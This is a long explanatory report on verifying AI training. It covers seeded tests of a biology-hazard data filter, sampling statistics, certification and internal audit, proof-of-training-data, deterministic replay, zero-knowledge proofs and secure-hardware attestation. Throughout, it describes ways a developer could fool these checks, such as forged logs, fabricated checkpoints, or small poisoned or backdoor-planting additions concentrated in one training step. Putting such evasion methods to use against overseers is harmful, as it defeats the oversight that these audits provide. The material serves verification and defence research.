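A well-designed filter does nothing if somebody switches it off, so the auditor also has to test its operation over the whole period. US auditors use the same sequence when they examine a company's controls over its financial reporting. Under a 2004 standard on the website of the SEC, the US securities regulator, they walked through the process, tested the design of the controls, and then tested their operation. The current standard for this work is *AS 2201*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US auditors.

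Companies can have good controls on paper that fail in practice. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident-handling policies but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017. At Boeing, audits related to the 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

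For the biology filter, an auditor can combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Compares the number of documents entering and leaving each batch | Invented log entries |
| Code versions | Checks which version and threshold ran on each date | Changes made outside the version-control system |
| Access records | Finds out who could alter or skip the filter | Someone using a colleague's account |
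| Interviews | Asks engineers separately what happens when the filter fails | Things that staff don't know or won't admit |
| Re-performance | Runs the same filter on the same batch and compares the results | Hazardous documents that the filter misses both times |

Interviews are a good way to find out where to look, but the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US accounting organisation, warns that asking management is not enough. It also says that a signature on a review provides little or no evidence that the review was effective. If a manager approved every change to the filter's threshold, the auditor should ask what she looked at and whether she ever rejected a change.

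### Sampling the records

Auditors often test a control by drawing a random sample of its records and counting failures. They call this attribute sampling, because each record either has the required attribute or lacks it. When the control is a data filter, a record might pass if it shows that the approved version of the filter ran on the whole batch.

Suppose the auditor checks 59 of the 11,000 batch records and finds no failures. If 5% of all the records were failures, the probability of finding none in 59 would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

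Many audits aim for about that level. Under the audit manual of HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US housing department, auditors use 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, tolerate a failure rate of 5% to 10%, and expect to find no failures in the sample. This may be good enough for checking whether officials filled in a form, but it is far too loose for the biology filter, because 5% of the batches would contain 55 million documents that might have skipped it.

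A larger sample helps. A table for auditors reproduced by McGraw Hill gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.0% for 300 records with no failures, and 1.6% if one of them fails. But software can compare the totals in all 11,000 records in seconds, so there is little reason to sample them for that. The auditor should sample only for checks that a person has to do, such as finding out why an engineer changed a setting.

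Random sampling can also miss clustered failures. If a faulty update disabled the filter for 50 consecutive batches one weekend, a sample of 59 batches would have only a 24% chance of including any of them. Since unchanged software normally does the same thing every time, the auditor could instead test each version of the filter once and put more effort into confirming that the list of versions is complete.

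An auditor might even be able to afford to rerun the filter on the whole dataset. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering 400 to 500 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At that speed, a billion documents would take three or four days and cost less than $15,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The rerun would find documents that skipped the filter but would have been removed by it. It would not find hazardous documents that the filter fails to detect.

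Sampling statistics have a similar limitation. PCAOB's *AS 2315* notes that, strictly speaking, they concern only whether a sample contains a proportionate share of the failures, not what the auditor does with them. If the developer forged the log of a skipped batch, the auditor could draw that record and count it as a success.

### Planting hazardous documents

To learn what the filter misses, the auditor needs documents whose correct treatment is already known. In a seeded test, the auditor puts known bad items into the pipeline and counts how many it catches:

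1. Biosecurity specialists prepare 300 documents that the filter ought to remove, in the forms such material takes online.
2. The auditor keeps a fingerprint of each document and adds them to the raw data, without telling the engineers who run the pipeline.
3. The engineers process the data as usual.
4. The auditor searches the output for the planted documents and finds out which step removed each of the others.
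5. The auditor deletes any that got through, so that the developer doesn't train on them.

If the filter caught only 99% of such documents, it would have a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300. A perfect score therefore supports a catch rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence.

That is a good result, but if the raw data held a million hazardous documents, up to 10,000 could remain.

| Planted documents, all caught | Lowest plausible catch rate | Hazardous documents that could remain out of a million |
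|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 99.99% | 100 |
| 3 million | 99.9999% | 1 |

No one is likely to write three million convincing hazardous documents, so a seeded test can't establish that the data contains no such documents. It can support a weaker claim about how many are likely to remain, if the auditor knows roughly how many there were at the start. The auditor can estimate that number from the 100 million documents the filter removed. If reviewers sample these and estimate that 990,000 were hazardous, and the filter catches 99% of hazardous documents, then it received about a million and missed about 10,000.

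The test is easy to spoil. An earlier step might discard 60 of the planted documents as duplicates or badly written text, leaving only 240 to test the biology filter. Even if the filter caught all 240, its true miss rate could still be about 1.25%. The engineers might also recognise the planted documents or pay special attention that week, much as a drug maker might run its trial in unusually clean air.

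Anthropic once ran a blind test of this kind by accident. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude for signs of nuclear weapons work. Some of the company's testers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and it caught those prompts. But Anthropic found that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to reproduce in synthetic data.

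### Do the planted documents resemble the real ones?

The calculation depends on the planted documents resembling the real hazardous ones. Suppose 90% of the million hazardous documents resemble the planted ones, and the filter catches 99% of those. The other 10% use unfamiliar vocabulary, and the filter catches only half of them. About 59,000 hazardous documents would remain, even though the filter caught every planted document in the test.

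*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several classifiers for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some. The hazardous examples were answers to questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to such weapons, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary science questions. The best classifier scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. One that needed much less compute scored 0.94.

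Chen and colleagues scanned the real training data with the classifier that needed less compute. Adding the higher-scoring classifier as a second step made the results worse. A model trained on data filtered through both steps did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that the real documents may have differed from the synthetic ones used to test the classifiers.

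Drug makers deal with this by testing with a hard case. For filters that remove bacteria from liquid drugs, they commonly use *Brevundimonas diminuta*, an unusually small bacterium. The FDA recommends using at least ten million per square centimetre of filter, and none may get through. An auditor could likewise plant documents that avoid the obvious keywords, come in several languages, or bury a few hazardous paragraphs in a long thesis. This would measure the catch rate for hard cases, which is more useful to a cautious overseer than an average. But while bacteria can be ranked by size, nobody has a comparable scale for how hard a document is to catch.

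### What one published filter caught

*Deep Ignorance* gives unusually detailed error rates for its filter, which targets dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The team tested its list of 6,178 keywords on 30,330 labelled documents. The list flagged 98.2% of the 10,809 documents that contained the targeted knowledge.

With so many documents, random error moves the 98% figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The choice of documents is a much bigger concern. About 90% of the documents that the list should have caught were scientific papers, or lectures, exams and articles that a language model had written from those papers. The other 1,027 were ordinary web documents, but the team had taken them from those that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them. The published rates support this, because they imply about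 193 misses whether or not the test includes the web documents. The 98% is therefore good evidence about scientific papers but very little about forum posts that describe the same things in other words.

The keyword list also flagged many harmless documents. A language model reviewed about 75,000 of the flagged web documents and classified only 11% as containing the target knowledge. The strictest version of the filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.42% of roughly 410 million documents. If the reviewed documents were typical, about 30 million of those removed were harmless. Sending the flagged documents on to the classifier keeps more of the harmless ones but can also let hazardous ones back in.

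Testing the finished model avoids the problem of unrealistic planted documents, because the model has learned from whatever actually got through the filter. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on biology questions from WMDP, after removing 405 that three other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. A model trained on unfiltered data got 43% of the remaining questions right, and one trained on strictly filtered data got 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the list of options, the filtered model scored 24%, about the same as guessing.

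This shows that the filter had an effect, but not how many documents it missed. The keyword list alone and the two-step version led to almost the same multiple-choice scores, 35.4% and 35.3%, although they removed very different amounts of text. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a larger one might learn more from the documents the filter missed.

The evidence on model size is somewhat encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford's filtering reduced performance in the unwanted subject more in larger models. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

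Outsiders rarely get figures like these for the data filters used to train commercial models. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, said that AI companies "don't really tell you anything" about this part of their work. An auditor who ran a seeded test on a commercial filter could publish its catch rate without revealing its keywords.

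### What a certificate covers

A company can already get its AI management certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard sets out what an AI management system should include, such as policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a routine for correcting problems. An annex lists 38 controls, several of which concern how the company acquires and prepares data and records its origin. The company decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

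An accredited certifier first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the company follows its own system. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

A certificate could show that the example developer has made somebody responsible for preparing the data and has assessed the risk of hazardous content. The standard doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require a seeded test. The certifier approves the management system, not the dataset or the model. A developer whose filter missed half of all hazardous documents could still hold a valid certificate if it had followed its procedures and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that every document passed through the filter, and almost no evidence that the data is free of hazardous instructions.

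### Auditors inside the company

Gomez and colleagues propose that the leading AI companies set up internal audit functions, as banks and listed companies do. The head of internal audit would report directly to the board, so the managers being audited couldn't easily suppress the findings. The team could test the models, the technical systems around them, and how the company makes decisions.

An internal team would be well placed to run seeded tests. It already works behind the company's security barriers, so it could plant documents several times a year without giving outsiders hazardous material or the filter's settings. It could also monitor changes to the pipeline. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They suggest supplementing annual audits with quick reviews of six to eight weeks and continuous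 automated checks.

They also say that policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, but auditors also need incident records, interviews and often technical logs to judge whether a control works. If the company refuses technical access even under tight security, the auditors should give only limited assurance.

The auditors would be employees, which is the obvious weakness. Outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself, and an auditor who had helped to build the filter would be judging her own work. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. This seems sensible for the biology filter, since few companies' auditors will know enough about biosecurity to prepare good test documents. But the paper only proposes this arrangement and doesn't test it at an AI company.

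### A good process with a poor standard

The main objection to process audits is that a company can run its process well but apply the wrong standard. Suppose the example developer defines "hazardous biology instructions" as complete laboratory protocols for 12 named pathogens. Its filter might catch every planted protocol, and its logs might be perfect. A troubleshooting guide for a thirteenth pathogen would still enter the training data, and the auditor could truthfully report that the filter met its standard.

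A standard can also be too broad. A random selection of keywords from *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing. A filter that removed everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the auditor should also measure how much harmless text the filter removes and ask whether the developer knowingly accepted that loss.

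The objection holds for audits that only compare a company's conduct with its own rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria where necessary, because otherwise an audit can become a "checkbox exercise". For the biology filter, biosecurity specialists would choose the planted documents without first reading the developer's definition. If the filter then missed the guide to the thirteenth pathogen, the test would expose a flaw in the standard as well as in the software.

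This works only if the specialists can agree on what is hazardous. Drug regulators have an easier job, because a vial is sterile if nothing in it is alive. According to the FDA, a manufacturer is also fully liable under US law for shipping any nonsterile vial, even if its media fills, which test the filling process, met the criteria.

Some AI developers avoid the difficulty by filtering out whole categories. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excludes all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. An auditor can check such a rule against a list of species without judging whether any particular genome is dangerous. Text about biology is harder to categorize, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filters based on classifiers are hard to get right for dual-use information. The auditor should therefore report separately on whether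 the filter met the developer's definition and whether biosecurity specialists thought the definition was adequate.

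## Can an auditor check a training run by repeating parts of it?

The completeness problem is that testing a filter or sampling a dataset can't establish that the example developer trained the model only on its billion documents. Even if the filter is excellent and every log entry is true, an engineer may also have trained the model on a library of pirated books.

Auditing training runs matters for contracts as well as regulation. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public trust that would collect web data and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would have to verify that companies claiming to use its data had used no other data.

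Training is a long calculation, so one way to check whether the finished weights came from the declared data is to repeat parts of the calculation and compare the results.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for a company to show that it trained a model itself. The company saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training, and a verifier repeats parts of the training between them. Other researchers later found ways to produce records that passed this check with less work than honest training (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, *SciCheck*, 2026).

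Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to let a regulator check which data produced a model's weights. This is harder to verify securely than ownership, because someone falsely claiming to own a model wants to spend less than honest training would cost, while a company hiding its data might be willing to spend more.

Their method, proof-of-training-data, has five steps:

1. The developer hands over the training transcript, and the verifier confirms that it ends with the weights of the model in question.
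2. The verifier computes a random seed from the data and checks that it produces the starting weights in the transcript.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised a 1% sample of the documents that the developer says came just before it.
4. The verifier looks for segments, the stretches between checkpoints, in which the weights moved unusually far or the model's performance jumped.
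5. The verifier retrains the suspicious segments and a few random ones.

The seed stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point, such as weights that had already learned from undisclosed data. The verifier takes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each document, and then hashes all the fingerprints together with a number *r* that the developer picks:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₐ*), *r*)

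The seed *s* fixes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document would produce a different seed and a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits a finished model.

The memorisation test relies on a quirk of training. For a while, a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts worse:

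memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen documents − loss on that document

If the developer trained on a document in a given segment, this number should usually rise between the checkpoints before and after. Computing the loss on a document takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it. The verifier computes the loss for four samples of 1% each (the segment's documents at two checkpoints, plus two comparison groups), so the test adds about 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3%, to the computation used for training. That figure doesn't include retraining any segments.

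When the verifier retrains a segment, the final weights won't match the reported checkpoint exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The verifier therefore divides the distance between the two sets of final weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the two versions. The segment passes if this ratio is below a chosen tolerance.

### What the tests caught

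Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also used checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. They then simulated several kinds of false transcript.

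| What the dishonest developer did | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the records of two different runs | Showed that memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly | The weights jumped at the join |
| Made up checkpoints instead of training | Caught it | Performance looked normal |
| Skipped 5% or more of a segment's declared data | Caught it | Retraining could confirm it |
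| Added undeclared data to a segment | Missed it | The weights moved unusually far, and retraining caught it |

The last row matters most for checking a claim that the developer used no other data. The memorisation test fails there because the verifier can only test whether a model has memorised documents she knows about. In these simulations, Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text, all of it computer code, to a single segment. Retraining distinguished both from honest training. It also detected the change when they added about 3% more text for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

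The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest had only one billion parameters. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect faded towards the end of training, and the test for skipped data was uninformative.

### How many segments should the auditor repeat?

Retraining is the expensive part. Repeating three of the 18 segments would cost a sixth as much as the whole run, or about $460,000 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose computing bill was an estimated $2.75 million.

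If the developer added undisclosed data to nine of the 18 segments and the auditor picks three at random, the chance that all three are unaltered is 9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16, or about 10%. The auditor therefore has about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered segment. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance of picking it is 3/18, or about 17%.

| Segments retrained, out of 18 | Cost as a share of training | Chance of a catch if 1 is altered | If 3 are altered | If 9 are altered |
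|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 44% | 90% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% | 73% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| 17 | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

These figures hold only if retraining always exposes an altered segment. Even then, if only one segment was altered, the auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run to be confident of finding it.

Saving checkpoints more often helps only against widespread cheating. If a developer had altered half of 180 shorter segments, retraining three would still catch it 88% of the time, with a tenth of the compute. But the chance of finding a single altered segment would fall below 2%.

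The auditor can do better than chance if the altered segment stands out, as it did in the GPT-2 simulations. But Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

As with random samples of documents, the developer has to commit to its records before anyone draws the segments. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. After the draw, it can delete the checkpoints that weren't selected. This reduced storage by a factor of five to 17 in their experiments, which used models with at most 500,000 parameters. They also tried to reduce the retraining by looking for odd statistics in the training record, but none of their detectors could distinguish fabricated runs from genuine ones.

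### What slips through

In the GPT-2 experiment, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, or 25,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The poisoning attack that Souly and colleagues tested needed only 250 documents. A 100,000-word novel would make up about 0.03% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such small additions, and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input).

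Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. The developer can't derive a seed from the data before training because the data doesn't exist yet. Training in several stages on fixed datasets is less of a problem, since each dataset can have its own seed.

The verifier sees the developer's secrets, including its data, code and weights. She also needs hardware that can reproduce a segment of the run, which may be hard to get if the developer designs its own chips.

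### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers store most numbers in training to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the answer. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 back to 1,000, and does the same when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), one Nvidia chip returns 0 and another returns 0.0020 for the same calculation. Such differences can accumulate over a training run and produce different weights.

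Honest runs don't always agree to the last bit, so the auditor can't treat every difference between the original and the repeated segment as evidence of an error or a lie. The auditor has to allow some difference, and a small amount of undisclosed data can go undetected within that allowance.

One way to make training repeatable on a different chip is to control the rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the developer trains at higher precision and records its rounding decisions so that an auditor can reproduce them. This slows training and takes a lot of storage. The method also didn't yet work for training spread across many machines, which rules out large models.

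*Verde* (2025) fixes the order of operations instead, using a software library that gives identical results on different hardware. The library added about 60% overhead when training a model with roughly a billion parameters. *Verde* also proposes a way to settle disputes. A customer has two providers run the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee recomputes a single disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the work of running the model. To use this on a secret training run, the auditor would need to find a second company that could repeat the whole job and that the developer trusted with its data.

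### Replaying a step exactly

Donaghy and colleagues used the same library for OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. To get the same results on different machines, they often had to copy the behaviour of the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library makes every other processor do the same.

The developer published a fingerprint of the model's state for each of the 80,957 training steps, and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare fingerprints. If the developer had added even one document to that step, the fingerprints would almost certainly differ.

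An auditor who replays randomly chosen steps is much more likely to catch small additions if they are spread across many steps. Suppose a developer secretly added 250 poisoned documents, one in each of 250 steps. An auditor who replayed a random 1% of all steps would have a 92% chance of hitting at least one. But a step normally holds about 3,500 documents, so the developer could put all 250 in the same step, and the chance would then be only 1%.

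Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work of checking every step. That would close the gap, but the volunteers together would have to do as much computing as the original run, and the developer would have to make all its data public. Exact reproducibility also made training about five times slower on the cluster they used than it was with optimised conventional software.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, present an approach that needs much less computation. Their software records fingerprints of the data, weights and other training state at every update, and links these records in a chain that breaks if anyone later changes one. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. On models with up to two billion parameters, the software added at most 19% to the training time. It detected almost all undeclared additions made at levels that earlier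 studies had found effective for poisoning, whereas the statistical test from Choi and colleagues often missed them.

However, Liu and Sharma spread the additions evenly through the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. The checking software also runs on the developer's own computers. They disguise its code and assume the developer can't alter or imitate it. That may be good enough for a research leaderboard, one of the uses they have in mind, but I would not expect it to stop a government or a large company with a strong reason to cheat.

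### At the scale of today's largest models

None of this work has removed the limits for the largest models. The biggest version of *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. But DeepSeek made its training software deterministic, so the same calculation on the same machines gives the same result to the last bit. It did this mainly to make debugging easier, and it reports "minimal performance overhead".

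This suggests that speed need not prevent exact replay at that scale. An auditor would probably still need the same kind of chips, because software that is deterministic on one machine can produce different results on another. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so replaying even 1% of the run would mean processing 330 billion tokens.

Reinforcement learning has also become easier to repeat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process prompts in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, which can change the answer. In September 2025 the company published software that removes this effect. A model running on it gave identical answers in 1,000 runs, but more slowly than usual. The company also helped extend the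 approach to reinforcement learning. *Detent* (2026) reports consistent answers for reinforcement learning at close to normal speed.

An auditor could regenerate a model's answers from a checkpoint and compare them with the answers in the training record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that outputs matched exactly when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips were the same. But some reinforcement learning data comes from outside the model, such as human ratings or pages from live websites. The auditor can't regenerate this data and needs other evidence that the record of it is accurate.

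### Repeating a run without seeing its secrets

A regulator may be able to inspect a transcript in confidence, but a rival company or government can't expect to. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the segments on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the verifier only fingerprints beforehand, and the data and weights would never leave the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar data centre for checks between countries. Another option is to repeat selected parts of the run inside secure hardware, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does for fine-tuning.

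Countries would also worry about undeclared training runs. Choi and colleagues compare their method to inspections of declared nuclear launchers under the New START treaty. The method can check a model that a country discloses, but it can't reveal that another model exists.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine partial repetition with an account of all the computing in a data centre. A small trusted cluster would repeat some of the declared work, while power meters and other sensors would help show whether the declared work explained the centre's total activity. They expect states could get around such technical checks until much more research is done. One unsolved problem is how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial repetition.

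*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring data centre traffic instead. A device at the edge of the data centre would fingerprint and timestamp everything going in or out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for all of it. If an engineer at the example developer brought in a library of pirated books after the device was running, the developer would have to explain that traffic or pass it off as something else.

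## Can zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware verify training on secret data?

An auditor who repeats part of a training run needs the data, or at least a computer that both sides trust with it. A developer that won't share its data on those terms can instead supply a mathematical proof that it trained the model as declared, or train on chips that produce a signed record of the work. In principle, either could verify that the example developer used its billion documents and nothing else, down to a single document.

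### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a fingerprint that a developer publishes to fix its data or weights. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the data, and the developer can't find different data that gives the same fingerprint. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the developer can later open a commitment at chosen positions. For example, the developer could reveal one document and prove that it was part of the committed data, without revealing the others.

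A zero-knowledge proof also lets the developer convince a verifier that it carried out a calculation correctly on the committed data, without revealing the data. Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, which many proof systems check with a method called sumcheck.

Suppose the secret calculation is *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + 2*x* + *y*. The developer claims that its four values, with *x* and *y* each set to 0 or 1, add up to 9.

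1. The developer adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaves *x* open, and sends the resulting formula, 7*x* + 1. The verifier checks that it gives 1 and 8 for the two values of *x*, which add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5, for which the formula gives 36. The developer now has to justify the 36, so it sends the formula for *g*(5, *y*), which is 16*y* + 10. This gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
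3. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 3, for which the second formula gives 58. She then checks that *g*(5, 3) really is 58.

A developer that falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8*x* + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would give a wrong value for almost any number the verifier picked. The developer would need another false formula to justify that value, and the last check would almost certainly expose the false claim. In some systems the verifier picks from about 2^255 numbers, so the chance of a false claim passing is negligible.

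A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs one value of the secret calculation, which the developer supplies by opening its commitment. Extra random numbers disguise the formulas so they reveal nothing about the data.

### Proving where the weights came from

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used proofs of this general kind to build a system called ZkAudit. In its first stage, the developer proves that the weights came from the committed data:

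1. The developer commits to every training item and publishes the list of commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the items, so the developer can't choose an order that gives the model a hidden behaviour.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves for each batch of data that it updated the weights correctly.
4. The developer publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.

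In the second stage, an outsider proposes a question about the data or the weights. The developer can refuse a question that would reveal too much, such as a request for the whole dataset. If it agrees to answer, it computes the answer and proves that it used the committed data and weights. The outsider learns only the answer and the model's architecture.

The team used small models, namely a film recommender and image classifiers with up to about 3.5 million parameters. For the largest classifier, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, so the team had to train the models with it, which reduced the classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

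In one audit, the team proved how closely the images in a set of 1,020 flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108, or about 10.6 cents an image. At that rate, the same audit of a billion items would cost about $106 million, on top of the cost of proving the training.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning. If someone had hidden 250 poisoned documents among the example developer's billion, the developer could still truthfully prove that it had trained on the committed data. The proof would reveal the use of an undeclared document, because the calculation would no longer match, but not that a declared document was harmful. Because the data is secret, outsiders are unlikely to find the harmful document either.

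### The cost of proving every step

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that folds the proof of each training step into the proof of the next. The final proof is about 1.4 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second however long the training lasted.

Producing the proof is much slower. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, proving each training step took 22 minutes in the first version of the work and about 15 minutes in the published version. At 15 minutes per step, proving the 80,957 training steps of the OPEN-1B language model one after another would take more than two years. In practice it would take far longer, because OPEN-1B has 160 times as many parameters as the classifier and processed about five million tokens per step.

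Xia and colleagues give several reasons why the proofs take so much computation and memory. AI chips are built for fast arithmetic on 8- or 16-bit numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the rest of the proof use about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

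That figure comes from a system for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the proofs would raise the computing bill from $2.75 million to $2.75 billion. Proving full training would probably be even less efficient, because all the weights change at every step, so the developer can't reuse one commitment to them.

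### Proving a score instead

Some researchers have stopped trying to prove every training step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) looked for another way to prove that training was correct. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves training out of the proof and proves only how well the finished model performs.

The auditor first chooses a measure and a range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test sequences only after this commitment, because a developer who saw them earlier could tune the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the committed model on the sequences and proves the score.

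Liang and colleagues report that a proof for a sequence of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking takes less than half a second, and the time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer has to do it only once.

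The team calculated these times by timing the main operations separately on artificial inputs and adding up the results, not by timing complete proofs. They estimated some of the operation times from measurements at other sizes. A sequence of 512 tokens is only about a page of text, and a test with 1,000 such sequences at 131 seconds each would occupy one chip for about a day and a half.

The method could still help with the claim about hazardous biology. A specialist could write new questions after the developer had committed to its model, and the developer could prove that the model did no better than guessing. This would be good evidence about the model's knowledge, but not about which data the developer used. A model might do badly even though its training data contained hazardous documents, or do well because it had combined information from ordinary textbooks.

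The novelist could learn a little more if an auditor submitted a passage from her book and had the developer prove how well the model predicts it. An unusually good prediction would suggest that the model had memorised the passage, though it might have done so from quotations on other websites. A poor prediction wouldn't show that the book was absent from the training data, since models don't memorise everything they train on. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

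### Training inside secure hardware

Secure hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs because the chips do the ordinary calculation and only have to record its inputs and outputs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The system runs in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read or change.

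When the virtual machine starts, the processor fingerprints its software. The software fingerprints the data and settings, trains the model, and fingerprints the resulting weights. Intel's security software then signs all of these fingerprints with a protected key. The H100 signs its own statement that it is genuine and running in secure mode. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with reference values from the chip makers and from whoever vouches for the software and data.

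Large datasets make this harder because they don't fit in the protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the developer could swap a document after the software fingerprints it but before training uses it. The software therefore fingerprints each document as it reads it for training.

Training software usually reads documents in random order, and a normal running fingerprint would change with the order. The system instead turns each document's fingerprint into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. If three documents had the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the result would be 105 in any order. Replacing the 5 with a 6 would change it to 126. Each number also depends on the document's position in the dataset, so the disk can't supply a different document from the one the software requested.

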